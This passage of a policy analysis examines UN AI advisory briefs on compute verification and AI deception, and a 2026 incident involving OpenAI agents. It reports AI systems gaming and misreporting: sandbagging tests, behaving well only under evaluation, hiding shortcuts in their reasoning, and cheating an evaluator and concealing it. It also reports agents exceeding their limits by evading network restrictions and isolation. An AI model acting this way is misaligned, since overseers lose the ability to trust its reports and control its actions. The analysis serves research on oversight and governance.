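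Kaplan would instead combine measures of what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI they do themselves. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. This approach is closer to the Board's audits than to its reporting scheme, and would require much more cooperation from developers than counting operations would.

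### Finding hidden data centres

A lower threshold also makes cheating easier, because a smaller data centre is enough to break the rule. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about a month, and 1,000 could do it in a little over nine months.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how far governments could lower a threshold before their checks stopped working. The search for secret data centres would fail first. Inspectors could still monitor declared data centres, because they can watch each chip, and governments could still track new chips, because so few factories make them.

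A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

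These results assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, but perhaps a million are not, which would be enough for such sites.

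The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Still, the claim that compute is detectable is much stronger for the huge training runs the Board had in mind than for those Kaplan describes.

Inspectors can be fooled even when they know where to look. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors test whether equipment works, and that trusted servers in known places measure how quickly a chip responds, since a fast response shows that the chip is nearby. They think such measures could be in place within about a year, which supports the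 Board's view that checking the location of chips is a realistic early step.

### Verification inside the hardware

The Board's other main proposal is to build verification into AI hardware. A chip or an attached device could prove facts about a training run without revealing the model or its data. Rival states might accept this more readily than human auditors, since they may not agree on an auditor. The hardware could also help protect models from theft.

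Some of the options need little new technology. Recent chips already support confidential computing, which would let a developer and an evaluator run an agreed test without seeing each other's private material. A determined state could probably defeat it, however. States could also fit existing data centres with tamper-detecting power meters, or jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for sensitive work. The most ambitious option is a new kind of chip that could attest to any property of a computation and perhaps block forbidden computations.

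The Board says it is unsure about hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic expert it cites estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. The Board doesn't name these experts or say how many held each view. It estimates that sophisticated checks on chips would take "a few years" to develop and install widely enough, so states would have to start with self-reporting and cryptographic records. States would also need to jointly inspect the equipment for secret backdoors and protect chips from tampering on their way to data centres.

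Later work makes the two-year estimate look much too optimistic. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those most useful for treaties were the least developed. For chips that count their own operations, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to start verification without redesigning chips. They would put a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would turn the data passing through into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, and send only the hashes to an inspector. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and have the developer send the original data to a secure facility, which would check the data against the work the developer had declared. They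 calculate that 3,200 random checks would give a 96% chance of catching a developer who had misreported one record in a thousand.

The design addresses the Board's concern about backdoors because neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Optical splitters let the developer see everything that goes to the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but have not built one yet. The device would do nothing about data centres that inspectors don't know exist.

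### How far the brief reflects Bengio's views

Bengio made much the same argument as the brief in October 2024, a month before the ISC asked for experts. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio (2024) wrote that a treaty on advanced AI could prevent an arms race only if countries first developed ways to verify compliance. He saw promise in hardware mechanisms and in the small number of companies that supply AI chips.

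For one of these mechanisms, Bengio cited a report hosted on his website, the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple. Ammann and Dalrymple, the brief's reviewers, were both then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA also commissioned a longer study by the same four, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), dated two months before the brief.

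Their idea, flexHEG, is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip to check every job against rules that several governments have agreed. An unsigned memo on Bengio's website, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), explains how this could cap the size of training runs, require a licence for large ones or make safety tests part of training. If someone tampered with the hardware, it would permanently disable itself. The memo set a goal of prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering, including flexHEG, among mechanisms without working prototypes.

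The brief's most ambitious hardware option closely resembles flexHEG. Both would check or enforce almost any rule about a computation, keep the developer's information confidential and resist physical tampering, even by a state. The reviewers may have suggested or corrected that passage, but the Board has not published its drafts.

Bengio had other ties to the reviewers. He thanked Dalrymple for feedback on the October 2024 paper. Bengio, Dalrymple, Ammann and Russell also co-wrote, with others, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. In August 2024 Bengio became scientific director of Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that Dalrymple led. Given these ties, people close to Bengio probably influenced the hardware section, but the ties don't show that he chose the reviewers or wrote any of that section. Dalrymple and Ammann were also obvious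 people to ask because they had co-written one of the main hardware proposals. The Board also kept the view that such hardware might be impossible, which does not suit flexHEG's supporters.

The evidence for Oxford's influence is stronger because it comes from the UN Scientific Advisory Board itself. The brief credits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with developing the reporting scheme. It says verification serves to detect violations, deter them and build confidence, an account it takes from a draft by Harack and colleagues. Harack attended the roundtable with Robert Trager, who co-directs the initiative. The brief also cites a paper Trager co-wrote on using cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation.

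To make its case for compute, the brief cites *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues. Bengio and Trager are both among the paper's many authors, although the brief's shortened reference leaves out their names. Bengio had therefore already endorsed the arguments about compute in print, as had a good part of the field.

The brief does not mention Bengio's greatest concern, that an AI might escape human control. The Board presents the danger as rivalry and mistrust between states, which members who disagree about catastrophic AI could more easily agree on.

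Li's influence is less evident. Her California report also supported outside testing and whistleblower protections, but those are common proposals in AI policy. The Board does not cite the report, whose final version came out in the same month as the brief, and neither of Li's two co-leaders was at the roundtable. In its list of routes, the Board gives audits and whistleblower protections one sentence each, and most of the brief is about compute and hardware.

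## The 2026 brief on AI deception

In *AI Deception*, a brief published on 19 March 2026, the Board warns that people could lose control of AI systems that mislead them. Its 2025 brief was about distrust between states and did not cover this danger.

UNU's page for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception* summarizes its argument in four paragraphs and includes a reading list. According to the summary, the Board thinks the tools for detecting and controlling deception are not keeping pace. It expects the risk to grow as AI becomes more capable and autonomous and people rely on it for more everyday decisions.

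### How the Board separates deception from error

The Board defines AI deception as an AI system misleading people or other systems about what it knows, intends or can do. It distinguishes deception from ordinary mistakes and from hallucinations, which are false statements that language models present as facts. For example, a chatbot is hallucinating if a lawyer asks it for a precedent and it makes up a plausible court case. It would be deceiving the lawyer if it had worked out that the lawyer's argument fails but called it strong because its training rewarded agreeable answers.

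The Board's wording doesn't quite capture this difference. On the UN and UNU websites, it defines deception as something that "involves behavior that shapes others' beliefs in misleading ways", which an invented court case also does. In the Board's definition on the SSRC's website, the behaviour "intentionally" shapes beliefs. That separates the two cases but requires someone to establish that a machine has intentions.

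Park, Goldstein and colleagues avoid this problem in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (2023), which is on the reading list. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their practical test is whether people would call the behaviour deceptive if a human did it. The chatbot that flatters the lawyer meets this definition because flattery reliably earns it better ratings, but the invented court case doesn't, because inventing it brings no such benefit.

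The Board's definition of AI deception does not cover AI that misleads people because its data are biased or out of date, a problem Marwala wrote about in 2024.

### The forms it takes

The Board gives five examples of deceptive behaviour:

- An AI system flatters users, agreeing with them even though it knows they are wrong.
- It hides what it can do, for instance by performing worse on a test than it could.
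- It appears aligned during evaluation, meaning that it behaves as its developers want while they are testing it and may behave differently later.
- It conceals its reasoning, so that its explanation of an answer leaves out the real grounds.
- It strategically misleads people or other AI systems to get something it is pursuing.

The Board says such behaviour has already appeared in both specialized and general-purpose models. Park and colleagues divide their survey into the same two categories and identify more than a dozen systems that learned to deceive. Their best-known specialized example is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may break them. Meta had tried to train CICERO to be honest, but it made false promises to other players.

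Flattery is the most familiar of the five, but hidden abilities and good behaviour under evaluation are more serious for oversight because they make safety tests unreliable. They also weaken the Board's suggestion in its 2025 brief that states could verify whether a developer had carried out the safety tests it promised. If a model can behave well for as long as a test lasts, inspectors could confirm that the test took place and still not know whether the model was safe.

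### Four causes

The Board gives four reasons why a system might become deceptive. One is that developers may unintentionally reward deception. If they train a model on users' ratings and users prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Another reason is that deception can bring a strategic advantage, as it did for CICERO.

A system may also have an incentive to hide behaviour that would lead developers to correct it or shut it down. Finally, a system can learn deceptive patterns from its training data and tasks. People's writing includes lies, bluffs and sales talk, and a model trained to imitate that writing can learn those as well.

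These explanations rest on very different assumptions about AI. A model can learn to flatter or to imitate a liar without planning anything, but to avoid shutdown it must in some sense anticipate what its developers will do and act to prevent it. This is much closer to Bengio's argument that capable agents will try to preserve themselves. A reader who doubts that argument can still accept the rest of the Board's account. This may have made the brief easier to agree on, since the Board's members differ about catastrophic risk.

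### What the Board fears

The Board's main concern is that deception will weaken human oversight. Safety measures become less reliable if AI systems can mislead the people evaluating them, hide their internal processes or manipulate the environment they operate in. The Board also warns that deceptive AI could worsen misinformation and political polarization and contribute to social instability, and refers to "large scale social and political disruptions".

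How deceptive AI could increase polarization is less obvious than how it could weaken oversight. Park and colleagues connect polarization with flattery, because a chatbot that tells users on the left and the right what each group wants to hear may make both surer of their existing views. This could happen even if the AI system had no plan of its own.

However, the Board's definition excludes much of the misinformation that people associate with AI. When a model writes a fake news story at a propagandist's request, the propagandist is deceiving the public, but the model is following instructions and hasn't misled anyone about what it knows, intends or can do. Better detection of deceptive AI would do little to reduce this kind of misinformation.

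### The remedies and a test of them

The Board discusses three ways to detect deception: analysing the text a system produces, testing its behaviour without looking inside it (black-box testing), and inspecting its internal workings. It says that all three help but none is sufficient on its own. Text analysis relies on what the system discloses, and black-box testing can miss behaviour that appears only outside the test. Internal inspection doesn't rely on disclosure in the same way, but in 2025 the Board had already judged it too weak to prove anything to a suspicious outsider.

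Developers can also try to prevent deception through better incentives, training methods that favour truthfulness, and limits on a system's autonomy and access. The Board thinks these measures may reduce deceptive behaviour but warns that systems may adapt to them.

Boyuan Chen and colleagues make a much stronger version of this warning in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), also on the reading list. They argue that countermeasures act like selection in evolution. Training removes the deception that developers can catch, so what remains is harder to catch. In their view, this becomes an arms race, and no fixed defence will last for a system's whole life.

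Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), published seven months after the brief, described a training run in which Google had accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone judging the model by its written reasoning. But the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

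This accident is good evidence for the Board's warning, and it came from a developer's ordinary work rather than from an experiment designed to produce deception. But it is one accident at one company, and the penalty applied to the text that people read to find out what a model is doing, so the result doesn't show that limits on access or rewards for honesty would fail in the same way. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, which suggests developers can avoid at least this version of the problem.

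The Board calls for stronger international cooperation, shared standards for evaluating models, and action before more advanced deceptive abilities become embedded in widely used systems. It says that regulation, monitoring and safer design must advance together. UNU's summary has nothing as specific as the reporting scheme in the 2025 brief, which makes the recommendations harder to act on.

### Where the ideas may have come from

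The contributors to the 2025 brief are fairly easy to identify because the Board thanked its roundtable participants and named its reviewers. UNU's summary of the deception brief names no one who took part, so the main evidence is the reading list and the Board's podcast.

The reading list has seven items, and Bengio is the lead author of two: the 2025 paper that proposed "Scientist AI" and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Two others have lead authors at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception. Charlotte Stix and colleagues wrote a primer on governing the AI systems that companies use internally, and Mikita Balesni and colleagues wrote about how a developer could use tests to argue that a model is not scheming. The remaining three are Park's survey, Chen's survey and a primer by Duan and colleagues on alignment and deception.

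The newest item on the list is Chen's survey, dated 27 November 2025. The list has the 2025 edition of the safety report, although the 2026 edition came out in February, the month before the brief. The Board therefore probably did most of its reading by the start of 2026.

Chen's survey has the clearest influence on the brief. Chen and colleagues sort deception into three levels: behavioural signalling, internal process deception and goal-environment exploitation. The Board fears, in UNU's words, that systems could "mislead evaluators, hide internal processes, or manipulate their operating environment". These three dangers closely match Chen's levels and come in the same order, so someone who worked on the brief or its summary very probably had those levels in mind. The Board also remarks that systems may adapt, which is a mild version of the arms race Chen describes.

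Park's survey accounts for much of the rest, including the division between specialized and general-purpose systems and the combination of political polarization with loss of control. A writer could have produced most of what UNU summarizes from these two surveys, without having read Bengio.

The summary omits the most distinctive ideas in Bengio's paper. In it, the Board does not propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI", and its call for limits on autonomy falls well short of Bengio's case against building general-purpose agents at all. Avoiding shutdown is a central idea in Bengio's work, but other researchers had written about it for years. The reading list therefore shows that the Board considered Bengio's work relevant, but not that he supplied the argument.

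The Board's podcast is better evidence of Bengio's role after the brief was published than of his role in writing it. The Board launched the podcast, *Science Forward*, on 19 May 2026 with a 14-minute episode on deceptive AI, in which Julia Bhattacharjee and Adam Day interviewed Bengio and Stix. UN Interviews carried the episode. Bengio was the obvious choice to explain the subject, whether or not he had much to do with the text, because he was one of the Board's few AI researchers and the most famous of them.

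Stix's appearance also has two possible explanations. Bengio may have suggested Stix, since the two had worked together on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired and which credits Stix as a contributor. But the Board had a good reason to invite Stix without any suggestion from Bengio, because Stix had written one of the seven works on the reading list.

### What 192 scientists told the Board

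Two months before the deception brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board published *Horizon Scanning 2026*, its yearly survey. The 192 contributors considered where science would most affect the UN's work over the next 12 months and the next five years. The survey's key messages do not mention deception or loss of control.

The experts concentrate on institutions. Governments, hospitals and research bodies are making AI part of their permanent infrastructure, and the Board reports that "governance gaps are the dominant source of risk". The main concerns are slow regulation, unequal access, opaque systems, misuse of data and declining trust. The experts want the UN to lead on global norms, equity, scientific capacity, the links between science and policy, climate and health. Gill and Marwala have argued for much of this, particularly a fairer share of AI for poorer countries.

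The survey is poor evidence that a few AI specialists steered the Board away from what most scientists worry about. It covered all of science and asked what mattered most to the UN, whereas a brief examines one subject closely. A scientist who put unequal access first might still have wanted a brief on deception. The survey and the brief also overlap, because a system that hides its reasoning is opaque in an especially troublesome way, and the Board's answer to deception includes regulation and shared standards.

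Ten days before *AI Deception*, the Board published a brief on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made one, but the Board wants international guardrails in place "well before mirror life becomes possible". The deception brief uses the same precautionary reasoning, though mirror life is far from Bengio's field. The Board seems willing to warn early about severe risks in general, and seems not to have needed Bengio to persuade it to do so for AI.

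The difference in emphasis shows that the Board's members, who choose the subjects, didn't simply follow the top priorities of its wider network when they chose deception. UNU's summary doesn't cover which countries would be able to test models for deception, a question that follows from the survey's concern with unequal access.

### The AI Panel's brief on agents

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its own brief on a closely related subject, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The Panel says the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards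 as AI agents advance* (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

Six months before the incident, the Board had warned that AI systems could mislead evaluators and manipulate their environment, and OpenAI's agents did both. The incident also exposed a weakness in one of the Board's remedies, because limits on access protect people only if the agents can't get around them.

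The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. In the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had feared for years that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was able to pursue it and operated in an environment that let it do so. He said all three conditions were present that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

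The Panel draws two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which companies know how to fix. The much more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security would contain such agents for a while but wouldn't make them trustworthy. The Panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it says that stopping these agents doesn't guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

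The Panel also sees the problem as international, since an AI failure can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognize every pattern. The Board had taken a similar view and recommended international cooperation and shared standards. The Panel made no recommendations and only reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments.

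There is no sign that the Panel built on the Board's work. The Panel says its brief builds on its own preliminary report and draws on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Neither the Panel's page for the brief nor its press release mentions the Board. In its questions and answers about the Panel, the United Nations calls the Board "a separate internal UN group". Bengio belongs to both bodies and could have carried ideas from one to the other, but the Panel had reason enough to write about deception because agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.
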